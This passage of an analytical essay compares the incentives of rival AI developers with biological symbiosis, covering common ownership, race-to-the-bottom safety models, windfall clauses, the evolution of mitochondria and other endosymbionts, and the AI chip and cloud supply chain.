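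Ederer and Pellegrino call the evidence mixed, and their estimates depend heavily on whose interests managers serve. They estimate that common ownership cost the US economy 13.2 per cent of the total gains from trade in 2021 if managers served their shareholders' combined interests, but only about 3.5 per cent if managers were well protected from shareholders. The calculated weights therefore indicate what would benefit shareholders, but they are a poor guide to what a company will do. Consumers bear the loss, because common ownership that gives a company a reason to cooperate with a rival on safety also gives it a reason to compete less on price.

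### Who owns the frontier developers?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its filing listed Amazon's stake after the sale as 14.7 per cent and Google's as 13.7 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) notes that both companies sell AI that competes with Anthropic's, but also rent it chips and resell its models.

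These stakes work differently in each direction. The following figures are inferred from the reported shareholdings. Google receives the equivalent of 13.7 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's profit, so if it maximises its own total earnings, its λ towards Anthropic is about 0.14. A restraint that cost Google 2 would have to save Anthropic more than 14.6 to be worthwhile for Google. Amazon's λ would be 0.15, or 0.24 if it converted all its notes. All three values are well below the 0.4 in the example, although income from chips and resale would raise them somewhat.

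In the other direction, λ is probably close to 0. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes, and a company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic's managers might still want to please Amazon and Google, but that would be because Anthropic depends on them as large suppliers, not because they own shares in it.

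Microsoft is closer to being a common owner in the economists' sense. It has a large stake in OpenAI, and it joined a group of chip and cloud companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares. Microsoft gains if either developer does well. But this would lead OpenAI to compete less aggressively with Anthropic only if OpenAI's managers put Microsoft's other investments ahead of their own company's sales.

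One developer that shares no owners with its rivals could undo much of the effect of common ownership. In a worked example by Backus and colleagues, a single competitor of this kind, such as a private or foreign company, greatly weakened the effect on prices. A Chinese developer without American shareholders would be in that position, and could take the customers that the others gave up by holding back.

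Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, says that technology companies buy stakes in AI developers as a hedge in case their own AI work fails. A hedge makes losing less damaging, which could affect how many risks companies take in a race for a single prize.

### Enmity in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

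A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. To the others it is worth 1 − e, where e is their "enmity". A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The quantity 1 − e therefore resembles λ, since both measure how much a company values a rival's success. But 1 − e is broader, because a company with no stake in its rival may still much prefer the rival's success to a disaster that ruins them both.

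Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at

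s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The table shows the average chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1.

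| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout, but it helps much less with five teams. Extra teams usually increase the risk because the leaders are likely to be closer together. The exception is when μ is large and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

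The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know anything about their positions, because they can then see when a small cut in safety would put them ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence that people respond to their position in a race. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

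Stakes the size of Google's would make little difference in this model. If each of two teams valued the other's victory at 0.137 of its own, enmity would be 0.863, and the risk of disaster when all capabilities are known would fall only from 67 to 61 per cent. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the model assumes that more safety always means less speed and that a disaster harms every team equally. Armstrong and colleagues suggest larger changes, such as building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects.

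### Promises to share the prize

OpenAI made one such promise in its 2018 charter. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Under the charter, this might apply if, for example, the project had a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. If OpenAI kept the promise, the race would have one fewer team at its most dangerous stage.

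But OpenAI would judge whether a rival met these conditions, and the charter set no penalty for deciding that none did. It also gave OpenAI no share of the other project's profits. OpenAI had promised to act as if λ were high, but the promise did not raise λ, so keeping the promise would depend on the conviction of whoever was in charge at the time.

A windfall clause would change what the companies stand to gain. Under this proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, developers commit in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how much companies mind the money going to good causes, from 0 (as good as winning it themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The losers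 benefit from the donations too, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If e is 0.5, d is 0.4 and the winner gives away half the prize, enmity falls to 0.31. If the winner gives away everything, enmity falls to 0 and every team chooses complete safety. Bova and colleagues found that in a race between two companies with μ at 2 and e at 0.5, both would do better by pledging the whole prize, provided d was no more than about 0.4. Each would give up part of the value of winning but would no longer face a disaster, and they would gain more from the pledge in more dangerous races.

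Getting every competitor to sign is harder. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if all competitors join. This protects those who sign but lets a single company block it. A company with enormous profits might also be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to enforce its pledge.

They argue that companies would rarely want to leave even after learning who was ahead, because the clause would still protect them from disaster. This depends on the leader believing that it is in danger. In their model, a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause would lose by signing it. A real leader that overestimated its safety could also expect to lose by signing.

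Current pledges are much smaller. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, October 2026) reported that Anthropic would give 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. If every developer gave away 5 per cent of the prize and d were 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 would fall only to 0.48 under the formula.

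## How did unrelated partners become a single cell?

Rival AI developers have no equivalent of kinship, so a lasting union among them would have to resemble those formed by unrelated organisms. The best known of these began more than 1.5 billion years ago, when the bacterium that became the mitochondrion entered its host, probably an archaeon (a member of a separate large group of single-celled organisms that, like bacteria, lack a nucleus). Almost every animal, plant and fungal cell now contains the bacterium's descendants, which cannot live anywhere else.

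### From neighbours to organelle

In most accounts, the two microbes first lived side by side and exchanged products. Microbes with different chemical abilities often do this, and some pairs can break down a substance that neither could alone, a partnership called syntrophy. In one account, the archaeon lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste. Close contact helps such partners because less of what they exchange drifts away.

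At some point the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon. Vertical transmission then began, meaning that each daughter cell received some of the bacteria when the host divided, so new hosts no longer had to find their own.

A bacterium inside a cell has a steady supply of food and can manage without many of its genes. In the bacteria that became mitochondria and chloroplasts, some of these genes disappeared and others moved into the host's DNA. *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* (Kelly, 2021) reports that mitochondria and chloroplasts keep fewer than 5 per cent of the genes found in their free-living relatives. A human mitochondrion contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, but its own DNA has fewer than 100 genes. The cell makes the other proteins outside the mitochondrion and brings them in.

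*Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) explains why importing proteins was a difficult step. Bacteria have machinery for sending proteins out, but it cannot simply run in reverse, so the cell had to evolve new channels through both of the bacterium's membranes. Most imported proteins carry a tag at one end. Receptors on the outer membrane recognise the tag and pass the protein to a channel, and a second channel takes it through the inner membrane. Most biologists treat protein import as the boundary between an endosymbiont and an organelle, a working part of the cell.

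The host also gained control over when the bacterium divided. Proteins made from genes in the nucleus now regulate how fast mitochondria multiply.

Kelly proposes that moving genes from the mitochondrion to the nucleus saved energy. A human cell has two copies of most nuclear genes but about 5,000 copies of its mitochondrial DNA, so moving a gene of 1,000 DNA letters saves the cell about 5 million letters. For most genes, this saves more energy than the cell spends importing the protein into the mitochondrion. The exceptions are proteins that the mitochondrion needs in very large amounts, which may help explain why it has kept any genes. Other biologists have suggested that the move protected genes from mutation, gave the host more control, or was bound to happen because bacterial DNA kept leaking into the nucleus. These explanations are compatible, and Kelly claims only that energy played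 a part.

### What biologists dispute about the order

Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, note that biologists still debate the order and number of events and which partners took part. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, explain why the question is so hard. The last common ancestor of all cells with nuclei already had a nucleus and mitochondria and could probably engulf prey, so comparing its living descendants cannot show which of these came first. Biologists also know of no bacterium that lives inside an archaeon today, so they have no second case to compare.

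Zachar and Boza doubt that the partnership began as a mutually beneficial exchange (syntrophy). The host may have swallowed the bacterium as food and failed to digest it, or kept a stock of bacteria alive inside itself and eaten some of them. Or the bacterium may have been a parasite that gradually became less harmful. They favour these exploitative origins because other endosymbioses have evolved from exploitation and none is known to have evolved from syntrophy. This is weak evidence, because a unique event may have no parallels, and they accept that none of the scenarios has direct support.

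Recent work gives the exchange theory some support. *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea* (Imachi, Nobu and colleagues, 2026) describes two strains, grown in the lab, from the archaeal lineage closest to cells with nuclei. Both live without oxygen and depend on exchanges with methane-producing microbes. Their cells are simple inside, which suggests (this is an inference) that an ancestor like them could not have swallowed a bacterium whole.

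The strains also have long protrusions, as do most of their cultured relatives. *海底古菌带来真核生物起源新线索* (冀, 2026), a news report on these archaea, describes an "inside-out" model in which such protrusions first brought the host into close contact with its partners, and a stable symbiosis developed gradually. But the report also mentions that some of the cultured archaea contain membrane-bound compartments, so not all of them are simple. All of them are modern organisms and may differ greatly from an ancestor that lived over a billion years ago.

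If Zachar and Boza are right, unrelated organisms can become one even if their relationship began with one eating or infecting the other. Whatever made the union last would then have developed later.

### What held the partners together

However the partnership began, the two microbes had to leave more descendants together than apart, or free-living competitors would have replaced them. Their complementary functions made this possible. Two microbes with the same abilities would have competed for the same food. One inference from this biology is that two AI developers with similar models and customers would have little to exchange.

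The benefit also has to be reliable. Algae living inside single-celled hosts can take more than they give in the dark. Zachar and Boza expect a host to become more dependent on a partner that feeds it constantly than on one that protects it only under certain conditions.

Mutual dependence keeps the partners together when the exchange temporarily stops benefiting one of them. A partner that can live alone may leave at that point, before either has adapted much to the other. But dependence doesn't prevent exploitation, since many parasites harm hosts they cannot live without.

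When partners reproduce together, exploitation also harms the exploiter. A symbiont that is passed on only through its host's offspring will have fewer descendants if it weakens its host.

Suppose each host carries a single strain of bacteria, and we measure a strain's success by the number of new hosts it reaches (the figures here are invented). A strain that does nothing for its host reaches 2 new hosts. Another strain uses a fifth of its resources to make a vitamin for its host, so it produces a fifth fewer bacteria that could infect other hosts, but its host has 3 offspring instead of 2.

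| How the bacteria reach new hosts | Without helping | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| All infect unrelated hosts | 2 | 1.6 |
| Half by each route | 2 | 2.3 |
| All pass to the host's own offspring | 2 | 3 |

A bacterial strain benefits from helping its host once vertical transmission, from host to offspring, accounts for more than about 29 per cent of total transmission. Helping lets the host produce more offspring, which benefits the strain only to the extent that its bacteria stay and are passed on to them rather than leaving to infect other hosts. The bacteria do not need to be related to the host.

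### Kinship among the symbionts

The example assumed one strain per host. Suppose instead that ten unrelated strains share a host and all pass to its offspring in proportion to their numbers. If all ten help, the host has 3 offspring and each strain gets a tenth of the places in them, equivalent to 0.30 of a host. If one strain stops helping, the host has only 2.9 offspring, but that strain outgrows the others and gets 12 per cent of the places, equivalent to 0.35 of a host. Each strain therefore does better if it stops helping while the others continue, even though none of them can reproduce without the host.

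Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, built a model to separate these two effects. Each symbiont spends a share x of its resources on helping the host, and whatever it spends slows its own growth. Let R be the relatedness among the symbionts in one host, and let h be the share of transmission that is horizontal, meaning that symbionts infect hosts other than their own host's offspring. Let s and f measure how steeply the host's survival and its number of offspring rise with the help it receives. Natural selection then settles at

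x = R × A / (R × A + 1 − R), where A = s + f × (1 − h)

The table gives the share of resources spent on helping when s and f are both 1.

| Relatedness among symbionts | All horizontal | Half and half | All vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the table, relatedness among the symbionts affects how much they help the host far more than their transmission route does. Clonal symbionts help as much as they can however they are transmitted, because a symbiont gains nothing by outgrowing copies of itself. Leeks and colleagues found that transmission has the larger effect only when more than three-quarters of transmission is horizontal, help raises the host's number of offspring more than four times as steeply as it raises the host's survival, and relatedness is neither 0 nor 1.

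Vertical transmission still matters, mainly because it raises relatedness. If k symbionts found the population in each new host, relatedness settles at

R = 1 / (1 + h × (k − 1))

With ten founders per host, the symbionts' relatedness (R) is 0.1 if every host picks up its symbionts from outside and 0.53 if only one host in ten does. If none does, R rises to 1 because each family of hosts eventually carries a single symbiont lineage. R is also 1 with a single founder, even if every host picks it up from outside.

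The model assumes that symbionts already depend completely on their hosts and that hosts cannot punish symbionts that fail to help. In some simulations, the symbionts split into a strain that helped and one that helped as little as possible, and both persisted. But there is strong support for the main result, that the bacteria cooperate best when they are close relatives of one another, as the cells of a body are. Kinship therefore matters in egalitarian transitions too, even though the host and its bacteria are unrelated. If the comparison extends to companies, which is an inference, several suppliers that all depend on one AI developer could each be tempted to leave the work of keeping it healthy to the others.

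### Why partners seldom give up independence

A symbiont that can live alone but does better with a host has the best of both worlds, so it is not obvious why evolution would ever remove the first option. Nguyen and van Baalen (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, modelled this from the symbiont's side. In simplified notation, a free-living symbiont breeds alone at rate p, dies at rate q and joins hosts at rate m. Each time it joins a host, it produces an average of a free-living offspring, including those from any copies of itself that pass to the host's young. It therefore leaves

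(p + m × a) / (m + q)

free-living descendants on average, and a new strain spreads if this number is above 1.

If p could rise without affecting anything else, strains with a higher p would always win and no symbiont would stop breeding alone. Nguyen and van Baalen therefore assume that resources spent on breeding leave less for finding hosts. Even with this trade-off, evolution in their model usually stopped at an intermediate point where symbionts used hosts but could still breed without them.

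A symbiont can give up independence completely only if its partnerships are very productive. Suppose it never breeds alone, so p is 0, and it joins hosts at the same rate as it dies. The formula then reduces to a ÷ 2, so each partnership has to produce two offspring just to keep the population steady. If partnerships are not productive enough, mutants that breed a little on their own can take over. As more symbionts find partners, fewer hosts remain free, so the ability to live alone becomes useful again.

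The model predicts that symbionts that sacrifice a lot to reach their hosts are the most likely to become dependent on them. The anthrax and cholera bacteria fit this prediction. The anthrax bacterium makes tough spores, which probably take a lot of resources, and cannot reproduce outside a host. The cholera bacterium makes no spores and can reproduce outside a host. But *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, also makes no spores and still seems unable to reproduce outside a host. Nguyen and van Baalen suggest that other sacrifices or larger benefits might explain exceptions like this, but nobody has measured these well enough to test the idea.

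The model also keeps the host's traits and the total number of hosts fixed, which leaves out any effect of the host's own evolution. It concerns symbionts that spend part of their lives outside the host. Nguyen and van Baalen accept that if a host engulfs a symbiont and all later transmission is vertical, the symbiont could become dependent without an intermediate stage. The mitochondrion may have evolved this way. They also cite van Baalen and Jansen's earlier argument that partners will give up independence only if their interests are completely aligned, which cannot happen while either spends part of its life outside the partnership.

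### Living partnerships at different stages

Several younger partnerships are only partly integrated. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a bacterium that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the alga cannot do itself. In return, the alga supplies the bacterium with carbon compounds. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) reported that the bacterium has become an early-stage organelle, which the researchers named the nitroplast. Berkeley Lab (2024) estimates that it is about 100 million years old.

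One piece of evidence is that each alga and its single nitroplast divide in step, as X-ray images from Berkeley Lab showed. The other is that the nitroplast imports proteins made by the alga. Sørensen and colleagues report over 350 such proteins, and 62 per cent of those found concentrated in the nitroplast have a distinctive extra piece at one end that probably tags them for import. Some of the imported proteins replace ones that the bacterium can no longer make, including one it needs to start building its own proteins.

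Researchers have found no genes that moved from the nitroplast to the alga's nucleus, so large-scale protein import can evolve before gene transfer. The evidence for import and timed division comes from only one of up to eight proposed sublineages of the bacterium, according to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*.

The partners' sizes also suggest that they grow as a unit. *Metabolic trade-offs constrain the cell size ratio in a nitrogen-fixing symbiosis* found that the ratio of their sizes hardly varies between species, and in a model this ratio gave the fastest joint growth.

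Yet the alga can live without its nitroplast. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* (Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory strain that lost its nitroplast and survived. The alga appears to have lost the ability to use nitrate, so it needs ammonia, which the researchers think came from other bacteria in the culture. Sørensen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the alga can lose its nitroplast when it has another source of nitrogen. That is reasonable, but Suzuki and colleagues did not test whether the extra nitrogen caused the loss, and another of their strains kept its nitroplast for about a year.

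The alga may also get nitrogen from its prey. Mak, Turk-Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Phagotrophy in the nitrogen-fixing haptophyte Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, found that each cell eats five to seven bacteria an hour. In the open ocean, where nitrogen is scarce, these sources may not be enough to replace the nitroplast.

The dependence is therefore one-sided, at least in the laboratory. The nitroplast has lost too many genes to live alone, but the alga needs only another supply of ammonia. By West and colleagues' condition of mutual dependence, this is not yet a complete major transition, even though the nitroplast counts as an organelle. (This is an inference, since they wrote before its discovery.)

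The single-celled insect parasite *Angomonas deanei* also carries one bacterium, which divides just before its host does. The bacterium supplies haem, some amino acids and other substances. Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, detected almost 5,800 proteins from the host and its bacterium, and assigned about half of them to a particular part of the cell. They placed only 11 of the host's proteins at the bacterium, and six of these have yet to be confirmed by other methods. Earlier experiments had shown that the bacterium needs two host proteins to divide. The host can therefore control its partner's reproduction with a few proteins, long before it supplies hundreds.

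Researchers have removed the bacterium from one strain of *Angomonas*, and the strain survived, but every attempt to remove it from another strain has failed. So hosts may differ in how much they depend on the same partner, even within a species.

The table compares these cases with three others. *Epithemia* is a group of diatoms (single-celled algae), and *Paulinella* is an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic organelle.

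| Host | What the partner supplies | Age of the partnership | Host-made proteins found in or at the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epithemia* | Nitrogen compounds | 12–35 million years | 6 |
| *Angomonas* | Haem, amino acids and other nutrients | 40–120 million years | 11 |
| *Braarudosphaera* | Nitrogen compounds | About 100 million years | Over 350 |
| *Paulinella* | Products of photosynthesis | 90–140 million years | Hundreds |
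| Human cells | Energy | Over 1.5 billion years | Most of over 1,000 |

In this table, older partners receive more proteins, but a long partnership does not guarantee a large number. Aphids have housed *Buchnera* for over 100 million years, and neither can reproduce without the other, yet Sørensen and colleagues report firm evidence that only one host protein enters the bacterium. The bacteria in *Epithemia* pass from parent to offspring and cannot live alone. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) cites these bacteria in questioning whether a stable union needs gene transfer and protein import at all. Extensive import also does not require mutual dependence, since the nitroplast imports many proteins while its host can still live alone.

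## Do AI companies that specialise come to depend on one another?

In the AI industry, the nearest equivalent of the archaeon and its bacterium is a developer and its suppliers. A developer trains models on chips it cannot make, which come from a factory that cannot train models. This specialisation could meet two of the requirements of an egalitarian transition, complementary functions and mutual dependence, even if the companies still grow or fail separately.

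Suppliers and developers depend on one another, although most suppliers need developers in general more than they need any particular one. Rival developers don't depend on each other in this way, because they make much the same product.

### When specialisation pays

An organism that spends time and energy on one task has less for the others. West and colleagues argue that natural selection tends to favour dividing tasks among individuals when returns accelerate, so that each extra unit of effort brings in more than the last. Returns can accelerate because a task gets more efficient with effort, or because two tasks interfere with each other. Some cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesise in one kind of cell and turn nitrogen gas into ammonia in another, because the oxygen from photosynthesis rapidly destroys the enzyme that makes ammonia.

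The table shows the effect for two companies that each have 10 units of effort to spend on tasks A and B (the figures are invented).

| How output rises with effort | Both split their effort equally | Each specialises in one task |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (effort squared) | 50 of A and 50 of B | 100 of A and 100 of B |
| Constant (equal to effort) | 10 of A and 10 of B | 10 of A and 10 of B |
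| Decelerating (square root of effort) | 4.5 of A and 4.5 of B | 3.2 of A and 3.2 of B |

Suppose every finished product needs one unit of A and one of B. With accelerating returns, a company working alone makes 25 products. If two companies specialise, one in A and the other in B, and swap half their output, each makes 50. But a specialist whose partner fails to deliver makes none. If p is the chance that the partner delivers, specialising is worthwhile only when 50 × p exceeds 25, so p must be above one-half. Giving up a task that a company could do itself is therefore worthwhile only if returns accelerate and its partner is fairly reliable.

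*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* identifies accelerating returns as one of three routes to specialisation, and finds that accelerating returns in just one of the two tasks can be enough. Another route starts from existing differences between individuals. Both routes seem to apply to AI suppliers, though this is an inference. Chipmakers were making chips long before anyone trained a large language model, and their work rewards scale and experience.

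### The supply chain, link by link

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019, so a competitor starting now could easily need more than a decade to reach that stage.

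The Taiwanese company TSMC buys these machines and makes chips that other companies have designed. Its share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent, according to the same data (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those in phones, and probably understate TSMC's lead in AI chips, which kept its advanced production lines full. Even TSMC takes years to open a new factory. It announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

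AI chips also need fast memory beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Memory of every kind was scarce in 2026. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter it reported in November, 93 per cent of its revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) tracks these contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that buyers may never use. Among the sellers, Oracle and Microsoft each had about $300 billion of the $1.57 trillion total, and Amazon had $248 billion. Among the buyers, OpenAI had committed $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. Microsoft was third, with $70.9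 billion.

The replacement times in the table are rough estimates inferred from how long such projects usually take.

| Link | Leading companies | Position in 2026 | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines | Over a decade |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Four years for a factory, longer to match its methods |
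| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost all fast memory for AI chips | About three years or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia | $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in a quarter | Two to three years, plus new software |
| Cloud data centres | Oracle, Microsoft | About 19% each of signed AI compute contracts | One to three years |
| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Buyers of 47% and 43% of that compute | Days to months for most customers |

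Companies near the start of the chain are therefore much harder to replace than those at the end, and TSMC appears to know this. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that supply-chain sources heard an "increasingly explicit assertion" of bargaining power in the company's October earnings call.

### How much each side would lose

Anthropic's IPO filings show in unusual detail how much one developer depends on other companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

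Three of the contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the compute. Sean calculated the yearly figures by spreading each minimum evenly over the term of its contract.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google breaks the contract and does not put it right |
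| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | As above, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These minimums make up about 31 per cent of Anthropic's total commitments, and none of the three suppliers accounts for more than 14 per cent. Google will become more important, since Anthropic expects to take another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chip capacity between 2028 and 2031.

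Keeping the freedom to leave is expensive too. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on this compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, according to Rijo. The loss doesn't measure the extra price of flexibility, because the $5.0 billion also paid for compute Anthropic needed, but it suggests why a developer short of capacity would accept a ten-year contract.

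Suppliers also depend on AI developers, but to very different degrees. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon equals about 19 per cent of the orders that Amazon's cloud business had yet to fulfil in September. Losing it would hurt, but Amazon has many other customers and a large retail business. Oracle is more exposed, because all of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire's tracker lists for it comes from OpenAI. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the largest commitments from AI developers at 9.9 times a year's revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale, a young data-centre company.

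Share prices suggest that investors see this connection. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. Oracle's shares fell 6 per cent that day, those of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8 per cent and Nvidia's fell 3 per cent. The gap came from a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners, so OpenAI had not lost any customers. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the record shows only that the shares fell after the report, not that the report caused the falls.

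Nvidia depends on a few large buyers. Three direct customers provided 16, 15 and 13 per cent of its revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia does not name them, and its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others, so these figures may not show whose demand it relies on. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which would leave it with a large bill if AI companies stopped buying. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, reports that Elon Musk wrote in November that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", referring to its co-founder Jensen Huang. If Musk is right, these deals would be a weak basis for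 permanent dependence, but he gave no evidence.

If one developer failed, its suppliers could offer the same chips and buildings to another. A supplier is like the lion in West and colleagues' example, which needs zebras but no particular zebra. Oracle comes closest to depending on a single partner, since few companies could take over its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI is as tightly bound to Oracle as Oracle is to OpenAI.

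### Deals that combine shares and purchases

Many suppliers have bought shares in the developers that buy from them. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic signed its $110 billion contract with Amazon the same month, so even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic should pay it more than four times that amount.

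AMD, a rival of Nvidia, reversed the usual direction of investment by offering a customer a stake in itself. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The warrants become usable in stages as OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. Each purchase of chips can therefore bring OpenAI closer to owning part of its supplier, and OpenAI also benefits if other customers choose AMD.

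These arrangements are the closest the industry comes to shared reproduction, in which neither partner can leave descendants without the other. If we treat a company's growth as its reproduction, a supplier that owns shares in its customer grows when the customer does, even when the customer's new business brings the supplier no sales. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, "primarily from our nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

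A developer and its suppliers are still much less tightly bound than a host and its mitochondria. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares. These generally become ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier can therefore sell its stake, and the developer goes on without it.

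A supplier's stake in a customer may also be too small to stop the supplier from putting itself first. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic would earn $10 of profit with chips it rents from Google, and that Google would earn $3 of profit on the rent. If Google took the chips back, it would lose that $3 and, with a 13.7 per cent stake in Anthropic, another $1.37 through its shares. Once its contracts allowed it, Google would gain by taking the chips back whenever its own AI products could earn more than $4.37 with them. Most of that $4.37 is lost profit on the rent, so in this example ordinary trade protects Anthropic more than Google's shareholding does.

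Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about Anthropic's business in their own plans (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### How companies avoid depending on a partner

Unlike a symbiont, which does not foresee that losing a gene will tie it to its host, managers can foresee dependence, and they spend heavily to avoid it. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company says this took "years of significant investment", but it lowers costs and makes any one supplier less important.

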